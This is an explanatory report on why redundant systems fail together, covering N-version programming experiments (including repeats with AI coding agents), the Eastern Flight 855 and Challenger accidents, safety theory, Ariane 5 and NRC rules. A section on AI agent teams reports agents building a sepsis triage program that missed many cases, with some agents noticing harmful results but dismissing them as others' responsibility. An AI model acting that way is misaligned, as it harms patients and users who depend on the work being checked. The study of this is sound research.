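Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, disputed the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics mainly complained that the students had followed a casual process and that a disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. In UCLA's own experiment, which had six versions in six languages, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not measure independence, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. UCLA had not published the failure rates needed for a proper test. Meanwhile, NASA had led a study of 20 programs from four universities, in which Kelly took part.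 It used methods close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

Joseph called 200 acceptance tests far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that 200 would be too few for such software, but the students had already tested their own programs, and a longer acceptance test would have removed the faults the experiment was meant to study. The students' programs were also much more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates.

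The critics also thought that a six-page specification left little room for diversity, whereas UCLA's had run to 64 pages. Knight and Leveson answered that the extra pages told the teams what algorithms to use and what intermediate values to compute, which would make the programs more alike. N-version programming in general has this problem, because versions that have to agree at several points during a calculation need to share some of its design.

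The reply makes a convincing case that nobody may assume independence, which is the point the experiment set out to settle. It is less informative about how strong the dependence usually is. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suggested that the interceptor problem might be close to a worst case because of error masking. Many of the problem's results are true if any one of several checks is true, so a wrong value from one check has no effect when another check is correctly true.

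Suppose two versions have unrelated faults, each of which gives a wrong value on 1 input in 100, and some other check hides any such error on 9 inputs in 10. Each version then visibly fails on 1 input in 1,000. The product rule predicts that both will visibly fail on 1 input in a million, but they actually do so on 1 in 100,000, because both versions' errors are visible on the same tenth of the inputs. Bishop estimated that this masking could raise coincident failures in the interceptor programs by a factor of ten to a hundred, which could account for much of what Knight and Leveson saw.

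But masking can't be the whole explanation, because NASA's programs, which processed readings from motion sensors, had little scope for it. Voting among three of them still cut the average failure rate only fourfold, mainly because several teams had misunderstood the specification or the problem in nearly the same way. In a later flight-control experiment with more thorough testing, the average improvement was about thirteenfold. A better process can therefore reduce the dependence, as the critics had argued, though some remained in these experiments.

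### Why isolation is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write from a specification. For any input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the fraction of those programs that fail on it, which serves as a measure of how difficult the input is. The argument then runs as follows:

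1. Choose one program at random. It fails on input *x* with probability θ(*x*). Averaged over the inputs that arise in use, its failure probability is μ, the mean of θ.
2. Choose a second program at random, without regard to the first. On that particular input, both fail with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), or θ(*x*)².
3. Average over the inputs. The probability that both programs fail is the mean of θ².
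4. The variance of θ is the mean of θ² minus μ². Rearranging gives the result:

P(both fail) = μ² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product rule. The second is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise, so when difficulty varies, versions written in complete isolation will on average fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two coins. Each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time under one set of conditions and 60 percent under another. If the two sets are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails 26 percent of the time, not 25, although neither coin affects the other.

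With software the effect can be far larger. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, each version fails on 10 percent of the hard ones, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. The product rule gives a joint failure rate of 1 in a million. But 1 input in 100 is hard, and both versions fail on 1 in 100 of those, so the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The variance accounts for 99 percent of that rate. If one version fails, the input must be hard, so the second version's chance of failing rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

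In the same example, a vote among three versions fails on 28 inputs in 100,000. That is between three and four times better than a single version, but it would be more than 300 times better if the versions failed independently. Adding more versions helps in this example, but slowly. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case in which the average program fails 2 times in 10,000 and the system must fail less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but with a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, the system needed seventeen.

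Voting can make failure more likely. If 60 percent of all possible programs fail on some input, a single version fails on it 60 percent of the time, but a vote among three fails 65 percent of the time because the majority is usually wrong, and adding more versions raises that rate further. As the number of versions grows, the vote's failure rate across all inputs approaches the proportion of inputs on which most programs fail, so extra versions cannot bring it close to zero unless such inputs are very rare.

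The result is an average over all the programs that might exist, so a particular pair can do better or worse. Nobody can measure θ for a real specification without commissioning a great many programs, so *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual. The model explains why failures are not independent, but engineers can't use it to calculate how far from independent they are.

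### When methods differ in what they find hard

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions produced by different methods. If method A finds input *x* difficult to degree θ_A(*x*) and method B to degree θ_B(*x*), the same steps give:

P(both fail) = μ_A × μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

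Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the versions then fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

The earlier example shows how little overlap this allows. Suppose each method finds 1 percent of inputs hard and fails on 10 percent of those, but the two hard sets only partly coincide:

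| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both versions fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times as often |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 50 times as often |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times as often |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | The same |
| 0% | Never | Better than independent |

Even when two methods share only a tenth of their hard inputs, their versions fail together ten times as often as the product rule predicts.

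Independently written programs sometimes have faults that never make them fail on the same input. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for the same reactor protection system. In some cases, a fault in one program could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and a fault in the same function of another could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two could never be wrong at once. Other pairs of faults in the project were strongly correlated, mostly because of problems in the specification, and the teams had not planned either outcome.

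The formula also covers a program and its checker. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI models that write software and AI models that test that software. A flaw escapes if the first model introduces it and the second misses it, so more flaws escape when the second tends to overlook the mistakes the first tends to make. Ghanem proposes measuring this overlap for each pair of models, because two companies with no organisational ties can still use the same model.

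### The experiment repeated with coding agents

For decades, cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming because each version needed its own team. AI coding agents, in which a language model writes, runs and corrects programs over many steps, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with agents in place of students. They used the original specification, 200 acceptance tests and a million random inputs.

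Five agent systems ran 23 models in total, and each model attempted the program once in each of Python, Rust and Pascal, for 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed. Twelve of the other 21 produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer. Of the 48 that passed, 27 never failed on the million inputs, compared with 6 of the students' 27. The average was 387 failures, and the worst program had 10,469.

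The failures were again far from independent:

| Versions | Number | Coincident failures expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| Python only | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust only | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal only | 13 | 3 | 419 |

Changing the language made little difference. Among pairs in different languages where both versions failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the agent system helped only slightly. The versions failed on exactly the same inputs in 55 percent of such pairs from different systems, compared with 65 percent from the same system.

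Most of the overlap involved two of the fifteen conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right calculation finds the smallest circle that contains the points. Many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same for some triangles but very different for a flat one. If two points are 10 units apart and the third is 1 unit to the side of their midpoint, a circle of radius 5 contains all three, while the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is between 5 and 13, a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that these points don't fit.

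Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle mistake seems to come more from difficulty than from ambiguity, since the specification requires checking whether the points fit in a circle and the agents solved a different problem. A smaller group of failures did come from ambiguity, because the specification did not make clear which of two angles to compare with a threshold. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it changes borderline results at limited precision, much as the students' use of cosines had done 40 years earlier.

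Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and counted a group as failing on an input when at least two of its members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. Sixty-eight percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of single versions, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is a useful engineering strategy.

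The average overstates how much voting helped most versions, because the single worst program accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average version would have failed about 173 times, and voting could have reduced that by about a third at most. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on less than one of the million inputs. Voting worked very well against one bad program but much less well against a mistake that many programs shared.

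### Twelve models and 224 problems

One geometric specification is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had each of twelve language models write programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems, with three prompt styles and five attempts for each combination. They discarded the 41 percent of programs that failed a few basic tests.

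For each pair of the remaining programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests, another fails *F*₂, and their failures are independent, the expected number that both fail is *F*₁*F*₂/*T*. On ordinary tests, 66 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than this, and on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72 percent did.

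They then measured how often a program, or a vote among several, passed every test for a problem. The average was 0.88 for a single program, 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. To see how much the shared failures had cost, they calculated the improvement that independent failures would have allowed and the fraction of it that voting achieved:

| How the three voting programs were chosen | Fraction of the possible gain achieved |
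|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 |

Using different models did the most to make the programs fail on different inputs. Asking one model to be unconventional, one of the three prompt styles, did almost nothing. The best combination of two models was still less reliable (0.97) than the best single model (0.98).

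Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of them had the same underlying flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values in the grid were arranged.

The study left out the largest models of its time, and the researchers chose moderately difficult problems because very easy or very hard ones reveal little about shared failures. Their chance baseline also treats all tests of one type as equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee showed that uneven difficulty is enough to make independently written programs fail together, so the results do not show whether the models failed together because some tests were harder or because the models share habits. The size of the effect matters more than its cause to someone deciding whether to rely on a vote.

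### Not independent, but still useful

N-version programming reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's data, and they never claimed it was useless. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a vote among three failed on about 40, some 94 percent fewer. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the vote's failure rate about fortyfold.

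Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that the decision should rest on comparing several versions with one very good version, because a project cannot choose perfect independence. Hatton concluded from the available evidence that several versions are more reliable and, in the long run, cost-effective, especially where failure is expensive. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agreed that experiments show diverse software to be more reliable on average than a single version.

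The objection to writing three versions is that the extra money could have gone into improving one. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a blog post, cites an analysis by Lui Sha, who found that a project with limited time and money should almost always put everything into a single version. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have limited the conversations in which software and system engineers catch mistakes in the requirements.

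Diminishing returns from debugging favour Hatton's side. Debugging tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each further correction improves a program less. Littlewood and colleagues cite IBM data in which a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. In the Knight-Leveson data, a single version would have had to be about seventeen times more reliable than the average one to match the vote. No experiment described here settles whether triple the budget would achieve that.

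Bishop compares relying on one version with relying on a group of three. If each version has a probability *p* of being free of faults, independently of the others, at least two of the three are fault-free with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). When *p* is 50 percent, the group is no safer than one version. At 90 percent, the risk falls from 10 percent for one version to 2.8 percent for three, and at 99 percent it falls from 1 percent to 0.03 percent. Diversity therefore adds most when the versions are already good, which makes voting a poor substitute for careful programming. The calculation would be too optimistic if a flaw in the specification misled all three teams.

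With coding agents, extra versions cost little, so the main alternative to a vote is to use the best model alone. Nogueira and colleagues found that this did at least as well as any combination, but it requires knowing which model is best for the task. All 48 programs in the repeated experiment had passed the same 200 tests, including one that later failed more than 10,000 times. A vote protects against choosing that program by mistake, and it can do so even if the programs' failures are not independent.

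A claim of extreme reliability requires either nearly independent failures or a good measurement of their dependence. For critical systems, American aviation rules in practice allow no more than one failure in a billion hours, and Knight and Leveson objected to relying on N-version programming to meet that standard. An average improvement is little guide to how the particular versions on an aircraft will perform. In NASA's experiment, between 60 and 80 percent of groups of three versions, depending on the operating mode, masked every failure, but about one group in ten reduced failures by a fifth or less. Engineers would need to see versions fail together to know which kind of group they have, and good versions do so too rarely for any practical test to measure.

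## People and organisations as the shared cause, 1983 to 2026

A wall can separate two pumps, but the same crew may service both and the same managers may misjudge both. The Lockheed L-1011 airliner had two engines under the wings and one at the tail, each with its own oil. On 5 May 1983, all three engines of one L-1011 lost nearly all their oil on the same flight.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 855

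The aircraft left Miami for Nassau at 08:56 with 172 people on board. About twenty minutes later, a warning light showed low oil pressure in the No. 2 engine. The crew shut it down and turned back to Miami, where the weather was better. Then the same warning lights for the other two engines came on, and all three oil gauges read zero.

The captain later put the chance of all three engines running out of oil together at "one in millions", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984). The crew therefore looked for a fault in the electrical supply that the gauges shared. This was sensible, since one electrical fault was far more likely than three unrelated leaks, and nothing the crew knew suggested that three leaks could have a single cause.

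The No. 3 engine stopped at 09:28 and the No. 1 engine five minutes later. The aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 while the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a landing at sea. On the third attempt, the crew restarted the No. 2 engine, which had escaped serious damage because they had shut it down early. They landed at 09:46 with no injuries.

During the night, two mechanics had replaced a magnetic plug, called a master chip detector, in each engine's oil system. The plug collects metal particles, which are a sign of wear. Two rubber O-rings should seal each plug into the oil line, but both mechanics had left them out, one on engines 1 and 3 and the other on engine 2.

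They normally took plugs with the rings already fitted from a cabinet in the foreman's office. That night the cabinet was empty, so one of them drew three plugs from the stockroom. Tags on the packages marked the parts as serviceable, and both men assumed the rings were in place. Their instructions were to fit new rings every time, but they were used to signing for that step without doing it.

The instructions also required them to turn each engine with its starter and look for leaks, but did not specify for how long. They turned each engine for about ten seconds. Eastern's later tests showed that a leak took about twenty seconds to appear.

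The missing rings were the root cause. The coupling factor was the maintenance visit, when mechanics with the same wrong belief fitted plugs from the same stock to all three engines. Using two mechanics didn't help because both held that belief.

Eastern had already had twelve incidents of oil loss in twenty months from badly fitted plugs or faulty rings, and none had stopped more than one engine. The airline estimated that it had changed more than 100,000 plugs since October 1981, so roughly one change in 8,000 had caused an incident. If such errors were independent, three would coincide on one aircraft less than once in 500 billion checks.

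Eastern's managers knew about the incidents but blamed individual mechanics and disciplined or retrained them. The airline's inspector at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed each time. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984) criticised the FAA for treating the incidents as unconnected. A regulator that accepts an operator's assumptions no longer checks them independently. Investigators also found this problem in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident.

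Twelve days after the flight, Eastern began supplying the rings in separate packages, so that mechanics had to fit them. It also required mechanics to turn the engine for at least 30 seconds during the leak test. Eastern had no further engine shutdowns from this cause in the ten months before the NTSB finished its report.

The FAA later limited "dual maintenance", which means doing the same kind of work on similar systems during one visit. Its rule for two-engine aircraft on routes far from an airport, as corrected in the Federal Register (2007), forbids such work where a mistake could disable an important system. The FAA's example is a mechanic who leaves the O-rings off several engines. If an airline can't avoid dual maintenance, it must use a different technician for each system or have a second qualified person supervise, and somebody must test the result. The rule was still in the online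 regulations in August 2026 (eCFR, *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*).

Flight 855 shows why spreading the work over several visits is safer than relying on that exception. Eastern had used two mechanics and tested all three engines. If the mechanics had changed the plug on only one engine that night, the same mistake would have disabled only that engine.

### The Challenger seals

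The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Two rubber O-rings sealed each of these joints, one behind the other, with the second as a backup.

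When a booster ignites, the pressure bends the joint and widens the gap that the rings must fill. The gap is fully open after about six-tenths of a second, so a squeezed ring has to spring back quickly to keep it sealed, and cold rubber springs back slowly. The joint that failed was at about −2°C, compared with about 12°C for the joints on the coldest earlier launch. Even on that flight, hot gas had passed the first ring in a joint and heated the second.

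The cold was the root cause of the rings' slow response, and the coupling factor was that both rings were made of the same rubber and sat in the same joint. Cold may also have disabled the backup ring by freezing rainwater in the joint. Challenger had stood through about seven inches of rain on the launch pad, and the Rogers Commission found that ice in a joint could push the second ring out of place.

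Thiokol, which built the boosters, first proposed two different kinds of seal, one pressed between flat faces and the other around the wall of the joint. It expected these to provide better redundancy because they depended on different manufacturing tolerances. With NASA's agreement, it then changed to two seals of the same kind, partly to make the rocket easier to assemble. Cold might also have stiffened two different seals, but the bending of the joint would have been less likely to defeat both.

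A 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted two memos objecting to the design, which a superior signed. The Rogers Commission found no reply to them.

In 1980, NASA classified the joint as "1R", meaning that the shuttle could be lost only if both seals failed. According to the same entry, nobody could verify that the second seal would work once the pressure passed about 40 percent of its maximum. Marshall removed the "R" in December 1982, after further tests, but managers still expected the second seal to work in most cases. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol kept the old label long afterwards.

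That expectation made damage to the first ring easier to accept. After a flight in February 1984 returned with burned rings, Thiokol told Marshall that the second ring would stay in place and was an adequate backup, and NASA kept flying. Management therefore linked the two rings, as temperature did, because confidence in the second ring weakened the case for repairing the first.

The Rogers Commission recommended that NASA change the joint and its seals, with outside experts overseeing the new design. NASA added a metal lip to limit the bending, heaters to keep the joint warm, and a third O-ring. A third ring alone would have been exposed to the same cold and bending as the other two. The lip and heaters made cold and bending less likely to affect any of the rings.

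### Perrow, Reason and Sagan

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, which Perrow called interactive complexity, and trouble spreads before anyone can stop it, which he called tight coupling. Safeguards can make this worse because they are also parts of the system. An eleventh component added to a system of ten might interact with any of the other ten. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt.

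Both accidents above have connections of this kind. Eastern's chip detectors were themselves a safeguard. After engine failures in 1981, the airline began checking them every 22 flight-hours instead of about every 90. This gave earlier warning of wear, but mechanics also disturbed the oil seals about four times as often.

Technicians tested the shuttle's O-rings by forcing air between them. NASA raised the air pressure fourfold because the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas could hide a leak at lower pressure. But the higher pressure was more likely to blow holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the first ring. The Rogers Commission counted O-ring problems in these joints on 14 percent of the flights tested at the lowest pressure and 56 percent of those tested at the highest. The groups were small, with 7 and 15 flights respectively, but the mechanism is clear.

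Perrow's theory explains less about why people ignored the warnings. Eastern's managers had twelve incidents to learn from, and Ray identified the weakness in the joint more than eight years before the accident, so at least some people could see these connections.

The psychologist James Reason pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, with their weaknesses as the holes. The holes open, close and move as circumstances change, and an accident happens when they line up and a hazard passes through every slice. Some holes are mistakes by the people doing the work, which Reason called active failures. Others are latent conditions, such as a vague procedure, that may go unnoticed for years.

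The Swiss cheese picture, which AI developers now use to describe their own safeguards, does not show why the holes line up. It looks the same whether the holes move independently or one management decision put a hole in the same place in several slices. Reason's written account does allow for a common cause, because a latent condition can weaken several defences together.

Before Flight 855, one belief led both mechanics to leave out the rings and not to look for them. The leak test failed for a different reason, since nobody had worked out how long it should last. Anyone using the picture to prevent a similar accident would need to know which holes had the same origin.

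Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied the argument to guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more of them. Sagan, a political scientist, gave three ways in which this could backfire:

- **Common-mode error:** every new guard is another person who might help a thief from inside.
- **Social shirking:** guards may neglect a task because they expect others to do it.
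- **Overcompensation:** people who feel better protected may take greater risks.

A simple model shows how the insider problem can outweigh the benefit of extra guards. Suppose each guard independently misses a thief 1 time in 10 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, and that one corrupt guard can let the thief past all the others. With *n* guards:

P(thief gets in) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ × (1 − 0.1ⁿ)

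The probability is 10 percent with one guard, 1.2 percent with two and 0.40 percent with three, but it rises to 0.41 percent with four and 1 percent with ten. Each guard here adds to the probability of the shared cause, which stayed fixed in the earlier model of layers.

The result depends on how much one insider can do. If guards need a colleague's key to open the store, one corrupt guard is much less dangerous. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that the argument is coherent, but not how often real guard forces reach the point where adding a guard reduces security. Sagan accepted that the argument was a reason to think carefully about how many guards to use, not proof that adding them would reduce security.

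Social shirking has more direct evidence, from experiments on what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students take part in a discussion over an intercom, during which one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were also listening.

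If five listeners each act with a probability of 31 percent, independently of one another, the chance that at least one acts is 84 percent, almost the same as for one person alone, so the four extra people add nothing. Someone who knew only how people behave alone would expect all five to fail to act in about one in 13,000 emergencies, but the real figure would be nearly one in six.

### Organisations that keep their checks working

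Other researchers thought this view too pessimistic. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which did dangerous work with few serious accidents. Examples included US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier's flight deck, crew members constantly checked one another's work, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing that looked unsafe. The researchers also found intensive training and a habit of reporting mistakes.

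Eastern responded to its incidents by disciplining each mechanic, which gave the others a reason to keep quiet about near misses. Information about earlier incidents did not reach the people fitting the plugs. At NASA, Ray could object to the design but couldn't stop a launch.

Rules can supply some of the missing authority. The regulations in the eCFR bar anyone from carrying out a required inspection of their own work. Inspectors must also belong to a separate part of the organisation, and ordinary maintenance managers can't overrule them. These rules protect an inspector who notices a problem, but they don't ensure that the inspector will question an assumption everyone in the hangar shares.

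The Berkeley researchers showed that independent checks can work for long periods. But they chose organisations with good records, so their studies can't show how much of the success came from the practices they described. Carrier crews also rehearse constantly and see many mistakes immediately, while an emergency backup may be in place for years before its first real use. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan found a history of near misses in the US military's control of nuclear weapons, despite its apparently excellent record. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that an organisation has kept its checks independent.

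### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also neglect a check when they work in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams whose agents all ran the same model. In the programming tasks, each team had a project manager, who divided the job into eight parts, and eight coders, who could not message one another. The researchers repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

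In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the patients provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

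More capable models did not consistently have wider gaps. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals. Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent, but some other models showed little difference.

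To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the programming tasks and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harmful results or tried to fix them. On the sepsis task, teams running Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw a problem but treated it as somebody else's job or explained it away.

The researchers then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over an ordinary team these three behaviours could account for, averaged across the five models:

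| Arrangement for the sepsis task | Gain in cases caught, percentage points | Share of the gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The document set out safety requirements for everyone, and it seems to have led the agents to make more cautious choices but not to test more. Using the safety lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy across the programming tasks. Peer review among the agents did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems.

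These percentages come from a statistical analysis rather than an experiment that varied only the checking. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to quote evidence for them. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a well-supported explanation for the sepsis results but a weaker one elsewhere.

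The sepsis failures could count as a common-cause failure whose root cause was how the manager divided the work. The manager gave eight coders narrow tasks and left nobody in charge of the whole. The shared model is less likely to explain the gap, because it did better when it worked alone. Alternatively, each agent may have checked less because others were present, like the students in Darley and Latané's experiment, in which case one safeguard was weakening another.

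The failure of one remedy supports the second explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues told every coder in some teams that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem they saw. This should have closed the gap if narrow instructions were the only cause, but it did not do so reliably. Naming one agent worked better. The evidence is not decisive, because the coders still had separate parts to build and both mechanisms may have been at work.

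The distinction affects how to test a team. To find a common cause, testers need to look for failures that coincide. But if agents check less when they work with others, each one fails more often in the team than alone. Multiplying the failure rates measured alone then gives too low a probability that all the agents fail together, even if their failures are otherwise independent. Testers can detect this only by measuring the agents in the team where they will work.

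## Rules for redundant digital control systems, 1993 to 2026

Eastern's two mechanics made the same mistake because they held the same belief. Redundant computers running the same program share every programming mistake, and they can all fail within a fraction of a second.

Identical pumps can share a defect too, but they seldom fail at the same time. Wyman and Johnson (1997), in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, explain that small differences in manufacture, surroundings and use spread such failures out over time. Suppose two pumps have seals with the same defect, each seal will fail at a random time in the coming year, and operators test both pumps every month. Eleven times out of twelve, the seals will fail in different months. The operators will then discover the first failure while the other pump still works, and they can inspect its seal.

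Strict quality control makes the pumps more alike, which can make joint failure more likely if the design is wrong. Software is the extreme case, because every copy is exact and an update can give all of them the same new fault. Redundant channels usually measure the same thing at about the same time, so an input that triggers the fault in one copy triggers it in the rest. In a 1994 guide to analysing computer-based protection systems, the NRC noted that engineers could usually assume common-cause failures in analogue equipment came from slow processes such as corrosion. They could not assume this for equipment that contained software.

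Wyman and Johnson describe a near miss at the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida. The plant used several identical controllers to switch emergency equipment onto its diesel generators. Each controller regularly tested itself and was supposed to abandon the test if a demand arrived. A programming error prevented that, and on one occasion a demand came, as part of an exercise, while all the controllers were testing themselves.

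### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the backup failed first, 36.7 seconds after the start of main engine ignition. The active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later, and the flight ended as follows:

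1. Software for aligning the units before launch was still running, although its results meant nothing after lift-off.
2. It calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and tried to convert it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767.
3. The number was too large, so the conversion failed in both units.
4. Each unit reported an error and shut down its processor, as the specification required.
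5. The main computer couldn't switch to the backup, which had already stopped. It treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
6. The rocket veered sharply, began to break up at about 39 seconds and destroyed itself.

The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where the alignment function kept running into the flight so that the launch team could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. They had done this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but its engineers kept the function so that the two rockets would have common software.

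Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause a conversion error. To stay within an 80 percent limit on the processor's workload, they protected only four. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of one of them, horizontal velocity, on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units against it. Full-flight simulations on the ground used software models in place of the real units.

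The inquiry board criticised the assumption behind the shutdown rule, which was that any failure would be a random hardware fault. Stopping a processor and switching to an identical backup makes sense when the hardware has broken, but on Ariane the rule turned off two units with no hardware fault. The board linked this to a belief that software "should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault". It preferred to presume software faulty until shown to be correct, and recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping.

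A backup with separately written software might have saved Ariane 5, but not if its programmers had also assumed Ariane 4's range of velocities. Turning off the alignment function at lift-off would have cost less and removed this fault from both units.

### The NRC's four positions

US regulators were worried about common-cause failures before reactors used digital protection systems. In 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor makers to examine their designs for such failures. By 1992, according to a draft position reproduced by the National Academies, NRC staff regarded software design errors as a credible common cause of failure that applicants had to consider.

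The NRC's commissioners approved a policy in July 1993. NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* contains its four positions:

1. The applicant must assess the system's defence in depth and diversity, and show that it has dealt adequately with vulnerabilities to common-cause failure.
2. For each event in the plant's accident analysis, the applicant must analyse each postulated common-cause failure and demonstrate enough diversity to cope.
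3. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a diverse way to perform the same function or a different one. The applicant must document why the same cause is unlikely to disable it.
4. The control room must have displays and manual controls for critical safety functions, independent of the safety computers and diverse from them.

The commissioners relaxed the staff's proposal. They placed these failures outside the events that a plant's basic design must withstand, so applicants could analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of the usual pessimistic ones. They also allowed manual controls that did not meet the standards for safety-grade equipment, and treated details such as hard wiring as general guidance.

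Under this policy, applicants had to assume that the failure would happen and show that the plant could cope with it. Nobody had to estimate its probability, which was an advantage because there was no reliable way to do so. But applicants might have to install the same backup against a very unlikely failure as against a plausible one.

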